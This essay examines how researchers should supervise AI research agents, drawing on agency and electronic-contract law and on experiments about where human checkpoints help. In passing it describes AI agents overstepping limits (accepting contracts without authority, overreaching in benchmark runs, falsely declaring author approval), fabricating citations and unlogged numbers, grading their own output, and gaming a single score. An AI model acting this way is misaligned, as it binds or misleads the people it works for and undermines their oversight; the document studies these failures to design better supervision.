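When the drug study's agent clicks "Accept" on a repository's data-use agreement, the researcher takes on new obligations, even though every file in the project folder stays intact. If the agent deletes the only copy of the extracted numbers, the researcher loses a month's work but takes on no new obligations. A backup would prevent that loss, but it wouldn't release the researcher from the data-use agreement.

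An action is consequential if it is hard or impossible to undo, or if it affects people outside the project. An action is binding if it creates a commitment that others may hold the principal to, such as a contract or a submission. Binding actions are nearly always consequential too, because the people who can hold the principal to them are outside the project, but many consequential actions are not binding.

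### Five properties that raise the stakes

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort and expense. This is often possible only for a limited time. If the university keeps backups for 30 days, the researcher can recover a deleted file on day 10 but not on day 45, so a mistake that nobody notices can become permanent. People can also compensate for some actions that they can't undo. A second email can correct a wrong figure in the first, although the recipient will have read both. Huang and Zhou describe agents that plan in steps that later actions can compensate for, an idea from distributed computing.

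How much harm a mistake does is separate from whether it can be reversed, because a reversible mistake can do a lot of it while it lasts. If an agent locks forty colleagues out of a shared database for a day, they lose forty working days between them, even if one click restores their access.

An action affects outsiders if it reaches people who haven't agreed to the project's risks and can't inspect its files, such as patients or journal editors. Exposure means that information reaches a person or system that didn't have it before. It is usually irreversible, because nobody can make a recipient forget, but it may leave the project's own files unchanged.

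A commitment gives someone a right, or at least a fair expectation, that the principal will do something. Cancelling it doesn't always end every obligation. For example, a data-use agreement might let the researcher withdraw with 60 days' notice but still forbid any attempt to identify patients for as long as copies of the data exist.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Reaches outsiders? | Exposes information? | Commits the principal? |
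|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has a backup | Yes, while the backup lasts | Small | No | No | No |
| Delete the only recording of an experiment | No | Large | No | No | No |
| Email an author to ask for a missing number | No | Small | Yes | A little | Rarely |
| Sign a data-use agreement | Partly, as some duties may continue | Large if the team breaks it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order a refundable $20 subscription | Yes, until the refund period ends | Small | Barely | Payment details | Yes |
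| Upload patient records to an online table reader | No | Large | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through the site's terms |

Suppose a designer used Huang and Zhou's method of sorting actions by reversibility and damage, but counted only damage to files or budgets. The agent could then order the subscription without asking, because it is cheap and refundable. But the subscription's terms might let the seller keep whatever the researcher uploads.

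### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law determines when one person's act legally binds another. US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control.

Agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act. Instructions never cover everything, so this includes implied authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do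 so, because the employer stressed urgency and set no price limit. By the same test, an assistant told to draft an email for the researcher to send could hardly believe they had permission to sign a contract.

An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent can act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Suppose the researcher tells the forty authors, "My assistant Sam handles all our data requests," and Sam agrees to pay one of them $500 to prepare some unpublished figures. Although the researcher never allowed this, the author may well be able to collect the $500 if that is a normal price for such work.

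Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects the author here because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones. Private limits therefore give the researcher little protection. Under the American Law Institute's rule, even a principal unknown to the outsider can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected. Even after the researcher dismisses Sam, Sam's apparent authority lasts for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe in it, so the researcher has to tell the authors that Sam has left.

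### Why the law treats a program as a tool

If Sam is software, these rules don't apply directly. Legal agency requires both sides to consent, and Desai and Riedl point out that a program can't. The law also relies on the threat of lawsuits and lost pay to keep human agents within their authority, and these threats don't deter a program. They conclude that AI agents are tools, and propose using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve.

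Software agents may have an advantage over human ones here. Outsiders often have to rely on a human agent's honesty to know who the principal is and what the agent may do, whereas two computer systems can exchange that information before a transaction goes through. A repository that checked such a record could refuse an agent's unauthorized click.

Without such checks, treating the agent as a tool leaves more of the risk with its user. Human agents who exceed their authority may have to pay for the deal themselves. With software, the only party the user might be able to pursue is the company that supplies it, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms to disclaim perfect operation.

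Under American commercial law, a program's actions can already bind the person who uses it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute adopted by 49 of the 50 states, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to initiate actions or respond to records without human review. The official comments call such a program a tool and attribute its actions to the person who uses it, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's advice. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats this provision almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the Act applies to AI agents that shop for people,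 including when they make errors.

The Act also treats an email as sent once it enters a system outside the sender's control, and as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses, even if nobody has opened it. An agent could therefore deliver an acceptance overnight, while both parties are asleep.

A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if that program gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. This rule probably wouldn't help the researcher with the data-use agreement, because the software made the mistake, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws leaves such cases to the general law of mistake. Even a person who had clicked "Accept" by accident would struggle to use the rule, because the comments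 treat mere access to information as a benefit, and deleting the file afterwards doesn't give that benefit back.

The Act covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and ordinary contract law still decides whether a contract exists and on what terms. The Act's drafters foresaw that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

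### Unexpected automated actions

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, deals with AI more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated action is treated as the action of whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the action was unexpected. This rule only establishes whose action it was, and what that person owes as a result depends on other law.

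Surprise can matter at that later point. Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the agent offers $300,000 for a dataset that the seller lists at $3,000. The seller couldn't enforce the offer, because the researcher could hardly have expected it and the seller should realise it is a mistake. The click on "Accept" is different because it looks like any other acceptance to the repository, so the second condition fails. The first is doubtful too, because agents in AuthorizationBench overreached in about a fifth of runs, and a researcher who knows that can't easily call an unauthorized click unforeseeable.

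The parties can also override the optional article by agreement, so a repository could write terms that make every click binding on users. UNCITRAL includes a separate rule that using an automated system doesn't excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

Many cases fall between an absurd offer and a normal one. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honoured the incorrect prices that their AI software had quoted to customers. An honest researcher may feel similarly bound by an agent's promise to an author, whatever a court would decide.

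Other bodies have since taken up the subject. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers the same year. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that companies could put in their own contracts, though the institute had not approved them as of May.

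### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026, a federal appeals court considered who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a district court ordered Perplexity in March to keep the agent off Amazon's site. The appeals court lifted the order on August 4. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

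The ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity is preliminary and narrow. It left open claims for breach of a website's terms, and the court noted that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker contacts the website directly. Amazon didn't sue its own customers, so the ruling doesn't settle what those customers might owe.

Still, the case is consistent with the commercial statutes in treating the user as the person who acts. If the drug study's agent downloaded 2,000 articles through the researcher's library account, in breach of the publisher's terms, the publisher would probably pursue the account holder first. The case also shows a weakness in having websites check an agent's authority. That works only if agents identify themselves, and Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent did not.

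### Binding moments in research

Many of a researcher's obligations are not contractual. Journals and ethics committees rarely sue researchers, but journals can refuse or retract a paper, and ethics committees can stop a study.

| Step | What becomes fixed | Who answers for it | What a person must see before agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol registration | A dated public version against which readers can check later changes | The named researchers | The exact text, and whether anyone has already looked at the results |
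| Ethics approval | What the team may do with participants or their records | The lead researcher and the institution | The full application, and any difference between it and the actual plan |
| Data-use agreement | Permitted uses, security rules and duties that may outlast the project | The institution that signs, and everyone who handles the data | All the terms, who has the power to sign, and whether the AI company would receive the data |
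| Purchase | The payment and the licence | The budget holder | The seller, the item, the full price, and the renewal and refund terms |
| Contact with participants | What people have heard from the study | The lead researcher | The final message, the recipient list and the wording that the ethics committee approved |
| Laboratory procedure | The loss of any samples it uses up, and any injury or contamination | The head of the laboratory and whoever starts the run | The materials, amounts and settings, what the run will use up, and how to stop it |
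| Submission | The authors' declarations, and a promise to offer the paper to one journal at a time | Every author | The final files, the author list and each declaration |
| Publication | A lasting public record, which later corrections add to but don't erase | Every author | The proofs, the licence and any fee |

A team can amend a registered protocol, but PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews, keeps the earlier versions public. If the agent registers a half-finished definition of the side effect, the team has to either follow it or explain publicly why they changed it. Readers may reasonably suspect that they changed it to get a better result.

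Ethics approval covers only the plan that the committee saw. If an agent adds a question about alcohol to a patient survey, the question is easy to delete before the survey goes out, but sending the survey with it takes the study beyond its approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (2025) recommends that qualified people review all protocol amendments, regulatory filings and reports of serious harm to patients, while an agent that uploads documents could work almost alone. Its two writers are executives at a company that sells trial software, so they have a commercial reason to favour automation and are unlikely to have listed too many tasks for human review.

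A researcher's approval may not be enough for an agent to accept a data-use agreement. At many universities, only a contracts office can sign one, and a researcher can't delegate a power they don't have. But if the university gave the repository reason to think its researchers could sign, apparent authority might bind the university anyway.

Laboratory steps can be irreversible without involving anyone outside the lab. If an automated system thaws a team's last twelve tissue samples at the wrong temperature, the team can never run the test that needed them, even though it has broken no agreement and disclosed no information.

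Agency law offers a useful standard for what to tell a person who must approve such steps. A human agent who wants the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that is normal for the job. The rule doesn't govern software, but a request that said only "Accept terms to continue?" would fail it. An AI agent could do better by attaching the terms, pointing out that they forbid sharing the data with other companies, and offering to draft an email to the authors instead.

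### Authorship and responsibility

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to approve the final version of a paper and agree to be accountable for it. It tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity or originality of the work. It also asks authors to disclose how they used AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, takes the same position. It adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, because it has no legal standing.

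An agent can fill in a submission form, but it can't approve the manuscript for the authors. If it ticks "All authors have approved this version" before they have, it makes a false statement in their names, even if the manuscript is excellent. Similarly, under agency law, if an agent performs an act that the principal can't delegate, it doesn't count as the principal's act.

These rules place responsibility on people who may be unable to exercise it. An author who sees only one analysis out of a hundred, as in Miao and colleagues' experiment, can sincerely approve a biased result. This limits what the rules can achieve, but it doesn't make the software a better candidate for authorship. It suggests that, before approving a paper, authors should ask how many analyses the agent ran.

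### Is it enough to ask before anything irreversible?

A single instruction to "ask before doing anything irreversible" would require the agent to ask before submitting the paper, thawing the samples or emailing an author. It would not cover the refundable subscription, and some other cases are harder.

Many small reversible steps can add up to a large change. Suppose the agent cleans the study's dataset with 150 edits, such as merging duplicate patients or reclassifying doubtful cases, and saves each one so that the researcher can undo it. If every edit raised the estimated risk by half a per cent, the total effect would be

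1.005¹⁵⁰ ≈ 2.11,

so the estimate would more than double without the agent ever having to ask. By the time anyone noticed, the analysis and the draft would depend on the edits, and undoing the twelfth might mean checking the 138 that followed.

For actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, Huang and Zhou recommend layers of containment, including limits on how often an agent can use a service and how much it can spend. They note that tighter limits make the agent less capable. Such limits would stop 150 small purchases, but not 150 permitted edits that all shift an estimate in the same direction. To catch those, the researcher needs to compare the cleaned dataset with the original and see how much the estimate has changed.

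A search query can reveal confidential data without changing anything. Suppose the agent finds an unusual case in the patient records and searches the web for similar ones, using the patient's age, home town, rare diagnosis and date of admission. Those details could identify the patient to whoever runs the search engine, even without a name, and sending them may breach the data-use agreement. Even if each search reveals only one detail, a company that logs all the searches can combine the details.

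The instruction handles this case badly under either interpretation. A strict one would require approval for every search, including the harmless ones in the protocol, because nobody can take back a query once it is sent. A looser one, covering only changes to files and accounts, would let this query through. It would be safer to deny open-web access to an agent that can read patient records. A second agent without access to the records could run the searches, using a description that the researcher had checked.

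An agent's action can be reversible at first and become irreversible once somebody relies on the result. Suppose the agent saves a provisional risk estimate in a folder that the study's collaborators can open, and one of them copies the number into a grant application due that evening. The researcher can still delete the file, but that doesn't remove the number from the application.

If the agent sends a seller a draft order, the seller may take it as a real one and start preparing the dataset. Under agency law, a researcher who notices the seller's mistake and doesn't correct it may be liable. Marking drafts "not for use" helps, but limiting who receives them is more reliable.

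A better instruction would name the properties that make an action consequential. The researcher could tell the agent to run the protocol's queries freely, but to ask before it sends anything else outside the project, contacts or commits anyone, or destroys something that has no backup. The agent would also have to stop for review after every 50 edits to the dataset. This instruction is longer than the original rule and will still miss cases. For example, the agent may not recognise that a button labelled "Continue" accepts a contract. The researcher can avoid relying on the agent to recognise this by not giving it a login for the repository.

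## Where in a research project a person should decide

If the drug study's agent had to ask before contacting, committing or destroying anything, it would avoid most kinds of lasting damage. But it could still apply a slightly wrong definition of the side effect to all 2,074 articles. That mistake stays inside the project folder, and the team can undo it by redoing the work. To catch it early, someone has to check the work between stages. The researcher only has time for a few of these checks, so their placement matters.

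### How errors accumulate

Suppose a project has ten stages, and each has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an error that spoils the final result. If the stages are independent, the chance of a clean run, with no errors at all, is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So a project can fail two times in five even though every stage is 95 per cent reliable.

Now add one review after stage three, which catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors made so far. The chance that one of those stages leaves an error behind falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent, and the chance of a clean run rises to

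0.99³ × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.68.

If a reviewer checks three of ten stages and catches only 14 per cent of the errors, the error rate at those three stages falls from 5 to 4.3 per cent. The chance of completing all ten stages without an error is then 0.957³ × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.61, about one percentage point higher than with no review. The reviewer may have spent as many hours as one who catches more errors.

| Reviews | Clean runs if a review catches 80% | Clean runs if it catches 14% |
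|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One, after stage 3 | 68% | 61% |
| One, after stage 5 | 74% | 62% |
| One, after stage 10 | 90% | 64% |
| Ten, each covering the stage just finished | 90% | 64% |

The table's calculation leaves out the work of correcting mistakes and assumes that a mistake is as easy to see at stage ten as at stage three. Under those assumptions, the researcher should wait until the end, because one final review does as well as ten separate ones when each error is checked once either way. In the drug study, correcting the definition before the search takes an afternoon. Correcting it after the draft means screening, extracting and analysing again, with the results already known. The mistake would also be harder to notice by then, because the manuscript would use the wrong definition throughout.

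The model also treats errors as independent, although early mistakes often cause later ones. If errors share a cause, they cluster in the same runs. With the same average error rate of 5 per cent, more than 60 per cent of runs would be free of errors, but a run that went wrong might contain five errors instead of one. This makes it more worthwhile to check the decision that caused them.

Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. The drug study's agent, for example, fixed its query after a database returned zero articles. The 60 per cent figure is therefore too pessimistic, but only for errors with a visible symptom. If the query had returned 600 articles instead of 860, the result would not have looked wrong.

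Finally, some stages are riskier than others. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an early system that turned a research idea into a written report through seven subtasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, it succeeded at an average of 94.3 per cent of subtasks, close to the figure in the calculation above. But it succeeded at the literature review only 60 per cent of the time and at the other six subtasks every time, so a person could have covered every failure by checking only the literature review. These rates appear to count completed subtasks, though, and a completed subtask can still contain mistakes.

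### A rule for when to review

A review is worth doing when

p × d × L > C.

Here p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it now, and C is the cost of the review, including any delay to the project.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the protocol defines the side effect badly, the researcher would notice 80 per cent of the time, and noticing would save 100 hours of later work. The review then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 hours on average, which justifies two hours of reading. If the researcher would notice only 14 per cent of the time, the review saves 1.4 hours, less than the reading takes. If the reference list has a 30 per cent chance of a formatting error, which the researcher would spot 90 per cent of the time and which would take an hour to fix later, checking it saves only about 16 minutes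 on average. People are often tempted to check what is easiest to check, and the rule helps them resist this.

Catching an error can save much less than the damage the error does. If a program will report a missing column in five minutes, a person who spots it first saves only five minutes. If the agent has already emailed forty authors, spotting a wrong number in the message saves very little. A person therefore has to review an irreversible step before the agent takes it, but can wait to review a dataset until it is finished.

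The rule doesn't count the harm done when reviewers make sound work worse. Nobody will know p and d exactly, but rough guesses are often enough because the losses differ so much between stages.

### Seven ways to supervise one pipeline

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the placement of reviews matters. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations of a finished paper. An earlier version had 12 stages, but it combined search, screening and note-taking in one step, which gave poor intermediate results that made later ones worse. Versions with more than 30 stages needed too much effort to rebuild the context at each step.

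The researchers ran the system on ten machine-learning topics under seven regimes of human intervention, from none to approval at every stage. Each finished paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptance.

| Regime | Where guidance entered | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean score | Accepted, of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 (25%) |
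| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 (50%) |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and paper draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 (37.5%) |
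| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 (50%) |

The targeted regime, CoPilot, did best. Three fixed gates doubled the acceptance rate compared with no guidance, and approval at every stage did no better than the three gates. Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that people should concentrate on a few important decisions.

Early and late guidance seemed to fix different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system could run. But a feasible experiment didn't guarantee sensible conclusions, and early guidance alone raised the mean score by only a quarter of a point. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements but couldn't supply measurements the system had never made, and four of the ten topics produced no valid paper.

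A well-placed question improved the paper on one topic, which was to compare ways of testing a model when data are scarce. Running on its own, the system tried eight methods, and all eight reported exactly zero error. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The software that compares the paper's numbers with the experiment's logs passed them because the zeros were real measurements. The resulting paper was complete but useless, and it scored 4. Under CoPilot, the system had guidance to verify that the methods gave different results, a check that anyone who had looked at the eight zeros would probably have thought of within a minute. That run reported real differences among nine methods and scored 8.

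Failures also tended to appear well after their causes. Of the 13 runs across all regimes that produced no valid paper, 11 stopped at stage 17, where the system is blocked from writing a draft without usable measurements. The cause usually lay several stages earlier, in missing software, an unavailable dataset or an experiment too big for its budget.

### How far to trust the seven regimes

The guidance in the experiment came from scripts of what an expert might say, with no live people involved. This makes the regimes easier to compare but removes much of what is hard about supervision, because a real supervisor may be tired by the twentieth approval or miss a problem that a script is written to raise.

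This makes the Step-by-Step result puzzling. Every regime received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all the guidance CoPilot had at its six stages, plus routine approvals elsewhere. Yet on topics that both regimes completed, Step-by-Step scored 2.16 points lower. Liu, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the routine approvals added noise. That is possible, but it is hard to see why 17 messages amounting to "go ahead" would lower the score so much. CoPilot could also pause when the system was uncertain, which may explain part of the gap.

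The paper also gives two different counts of interventions for each regime, 6 and 19 for CoPilot and 23 and 29 for Step-by-Step. If the higher figures are right, CoPilot needed about two-thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step, in which a person approves everything, rather than about a quarter.

The eight scores of zero came from stage 20, the system's own quality check. If the other scores did too, the system was marking its own work, and several regimes inserted guidance at the stage that gave the mark. A separate test, run without any guidance, gives some reason to doubt this marking. When the researchers removed the software that compares a paper's numbers with the logs, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, and three of those five contained numbers that appeared in no record of the experiments.

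The sample is small, too. CoPilot's 87.5 per cent is seven papers out of eight, or seven topics out of ten if we count its two failed runs. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step really had the same acceptance rate, chance would produce a gap this large in CoPilot's favour about one time in eight, by a simple test that treats the papers as independent. The figure is more than one in four for the gap between Gate-Only and Full-Auto, and about one in fifty for the gap between CoPilot and Full-Auto. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some guidance helps this system, but weak evidence that approving every stage is worse than approving six.

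### Two other comparisons

*Agent Laboratory* had already tested checkpoints with real people, using models that are now well out of date. At the end of each subtask, a researcher could let the system continue or make it repeat the subtask with notes, such as a request to add a missing article. Outside reviewers gave papers produced this way an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers that the system wrote alone. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.85.

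The improvement was mostly in technical quality and soundness. Scores for significance and contribution hardly changed, even though the researchers could comment on every stage. Some researchers had trouble getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, so a checkpoint where the person can only send notes may give less control than it seems to. The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the researchers chose their own topics for half of the guided papers.

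In its most useful result, an AI reviewer gave the unguided papers an average score of 6.1, above the conference's average for accepted papers, while people gave the same papers 3.8. The AI's scores also didn't predict the people's scores. Newer models may well be better judges, but this 2.3-point gap is larger than the one between Step-by-Step and CoPilot, so it would be good to have people rescore AutoResearchClaw's papers.

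*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from guidance. The researchers compared a paper that their system, PaperClaw, wrote alone with one that it wrote under a person's continuous guidance. Anthropic's Claude scored both without knowing which system had written them. In the results table, the unguided paper scored 6.5 and the guided one 7.0, but in the text both scored 7.0. The papers were on different topics, so neither set of scores is much evidence about the effect of guidance.

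Another unguided PaperClaw draft stalled before measuring anything and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues infer that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible and fits the case of the eight zeros, but they don't report anyone rescuing the stalled draft. If they are right, the best time to step in is when a run is going wrong, and the researcher needs a way to tell when that happens.

### Fixed gates, uncertainty and plan approval

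The simplest arrangement is a fixed gate, a checkpoint that always comes at the same place. The researcher knows when to set aside an hour, and the agent cannot skip it. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes eight gates for a manuscript, from approving the scope to releasing the final version. Each gate has written conditions under which the work must not pass, so the reviewer knows what to look for. For example, a number in the draft fails if nobody can trace it to a source or a run of the code.

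Jha and colleagues tested their rules on citations, using two commercial models. When pressed to cover a topic fully, models without the rules made up as many as 25 per cent of their citations and never reported a gap in the evidence. With the rules, they made up none and marked the gaps. Because a program scored the test, the results show that clear conditions help models, but not that people apply them well at a gate.

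Fixed gates pause a project at the same stages whether or not anything is wrong. AutoResearchClaw's alternative, SmartPause, estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for a person when its estimate passes a threshold. The threshold depends on past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher has tended to overrule it and less often where the researcher has nearly always approved.

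This saves the person's attention if the system is uncertain about the right things. A model that confidently misreads a table will not pause, and nothing about the eight zeros suggests that the system was uncertain. Learning from approvals adds another risk, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading trains the system to stop pausing. Liu, Qiu and colleagues didn't test SmartPause separately from CoPilot's six stages, so we don't know how much it contributed.

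It may be safer to tie pauses to events that ordinary software can detect, because these don't depend on the model's confidence. In the drug study, the agent could stop whenever a search returns nothing, a file won't open, or an edit to the dataset moves the estimated risk by more than 10 per cent. These triggers will miss problems that nobody thought of, which is a reason to keep some fixed gates as well.

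Plan approval puts the checkpoint before the work begins, when changes are easiest. Reviewing a plan takes little time because it is short. Approval can also prevent people or agents from adjusting the standard to fit the results. Before PaperClaw runs anything, it fixes the datasets, the comparison, the target and what would count for or against each hypothesis. The system may not relax these criteria afterwards. Committing to one statistical model in advance would have prevented the agents that Miao and colleagues studied from choosing among a hundred.

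But a person who approves a plan approves only what is in it. The drug study's plan would not mention a database that requires search terms in another format, or nine studies that report one side effect and sixty that report a milder one. AutoResearchClaw's Pre-Experiment regime, which is close to plan approval alone, did only slightly better than no guidance. Plan approval seems to work best alongside a later check that the agent followed the plan and that the plan still makes sense.

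In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) combine these arrangements in a system for machine-learning theory. The system has fixed gates between stages and is supposed to stop and ask for direction when more work seems likely to add little. They aim to get from a strong hypothesis to a serious article with no more than ten human interventions, and they estimate that researchers now need around a thousand prompts. They had not yet measured whether the system achieves this. A fixed allowance of interventions is still useful for planning, because the researcher has to choose which ten decisions matter most.

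### When a machine can check the result

Checkpoints during a project matter much less when a machine can test the final answer. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous computer science problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with "no human input", generating 14 million tokens in the process. People then helped improve the presentation. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on to show that other problems are hard.

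The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. If the model used ten million tokens on bad ideas, that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. A person at a checkpoint halfway through might even have done harm by stopping an approach that looked hopeless.

A reliable check also makes it possible to try many times. Suppose an agent has only a 2 per cent chance of getting a hard proof right. In 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

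1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98,

and the checker picks out the successes. Without a checker, the same 200 attempts give the researcher 200 manuscripts, of which about four are right, and no easy way to tell which four.

Anthropic describes another case that needed very little direction. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas without success, and Sumner asked it to try again. It then coordinated about 60 helper agents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound. The helpers ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the values that the hypothesis is about. These checks can't prove a result, but they rule out many wrong ideas without taking up anyone's time.

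This is the strongest case against routine checkpoints, and it seems right where it applies. People still have two jobs, and one is to make sure the machine checked the right thing. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's own refutation of the same hypothesis. A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what its readers think it means. This takes far less work than following the whole proof.

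The other job is to control what the agent does while it looks for the answer. A valid proof doesn't reverse a $3,000 purchase or recall an email that the agent sent while working on it. An agent working on mathematics in a sandbox has little ability to spend money or send email, so the person directing it can safely leave it alone for days. An agent with a purchasing account still needs approval before it spends money, even if its final answer is easy to check.

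### Why most empirical research has no such check

The drug study is about patients, and no program can determine from the finished manuscript whether the drug causes the side effect. Whether the manuscript's conclusion is right depends on whether doctors recorded the cases correctly, whether the search found the relevant studies, and whether people who take the drug were already less healthy than those who don't. A wrong conclusion could fit all the team's data. Much larger studies might answer the question in ten years, too late to help the agent.

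*pAI/MSc* contrasts academic research with AutoResearch, a system in which an agent improves a program for training a language model. The agent edits one file, tests each change in at most five minutes, and uses a single number to judge whether the change helped. Academic research has many more possible next steps and may take years to show its value, and no single score measures whether a result is new, correct and important. An agent given such a score anyway might learn to raise it without improving the research.

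Machines can still check parts of an empirical project. In the drug study, a program can confirm that the agent ran the protocol's exact queries, that every reference exists, that the totals add up and that each number in the draft matches the dataset. A person who does these checks by hand wastes attention that other decisions need. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds that AI is strongest in structured work like this, where something outside the model can test the output.

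These checks can't answer the scientific question. A number can match a dataset that is wrong, and Kong and colleagues note that code may run without errors while implementing the wrong method. For this reason, Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave several judgements to people, including whether a result is new, what to compare it with, and whether the measurements answer the question. Models may get better at these judgements, but people can't yet check a model's answers the way Lean checks a proof.

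### Checkpoints in the drug study

The review rule can help place the researcher's own checkpoints. The numbers in this table are illustrative guesses that a team would replace with its own. The last column shows the saving from a reviewer who catches only 14 per cent of errors.

| What the researcher reviews | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Hours saved if caught | Average saving | Cost of review | Average saving at 14% |
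|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 20% | 70% | 150 | 21 hours | 3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| List of articles from the search | 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Screening decisions | 20% | 50% | 60 | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Extracted dataset | 30% | 70% | 40 | 8.4 hours | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Analysis, before drafting | 20% | 50% | 30 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 0.8 hours |

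Based on these guesses, the researcher should review everything except the list of articles. The savings overlap a little, since someone might notice a bad protocol during screening and lose fewer than 150 hours. With a poor reviewer, only the protocol is worth checking. Adding checkpoints wouldn't help in that case, and the researcher would do better to make the existing ones easier to use.

The researcher should review and approve the protocol before anyone has seen a result. They decide what counts as the side effect, which patients to include and which analysis will be the main one. Some studies won't fit the definition, so the researcher should also decide what the agent must do with them.

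Software can check the search by comparing the queries with the protocol and testing whether the list includes, say, ten relevant studies the researcher already knows. If two are missing, the agent pauses.

During screening, the researcher can't read all 2,074 abstracts again. They could read every borderline case, a random sample of the exclusions, and the list of files the agent couldn't open. That list is short, and it might contain the largest study. If the sample turns up a serious mistake, the agent should screen the whole group again instead of correcting only the article it got wrong.

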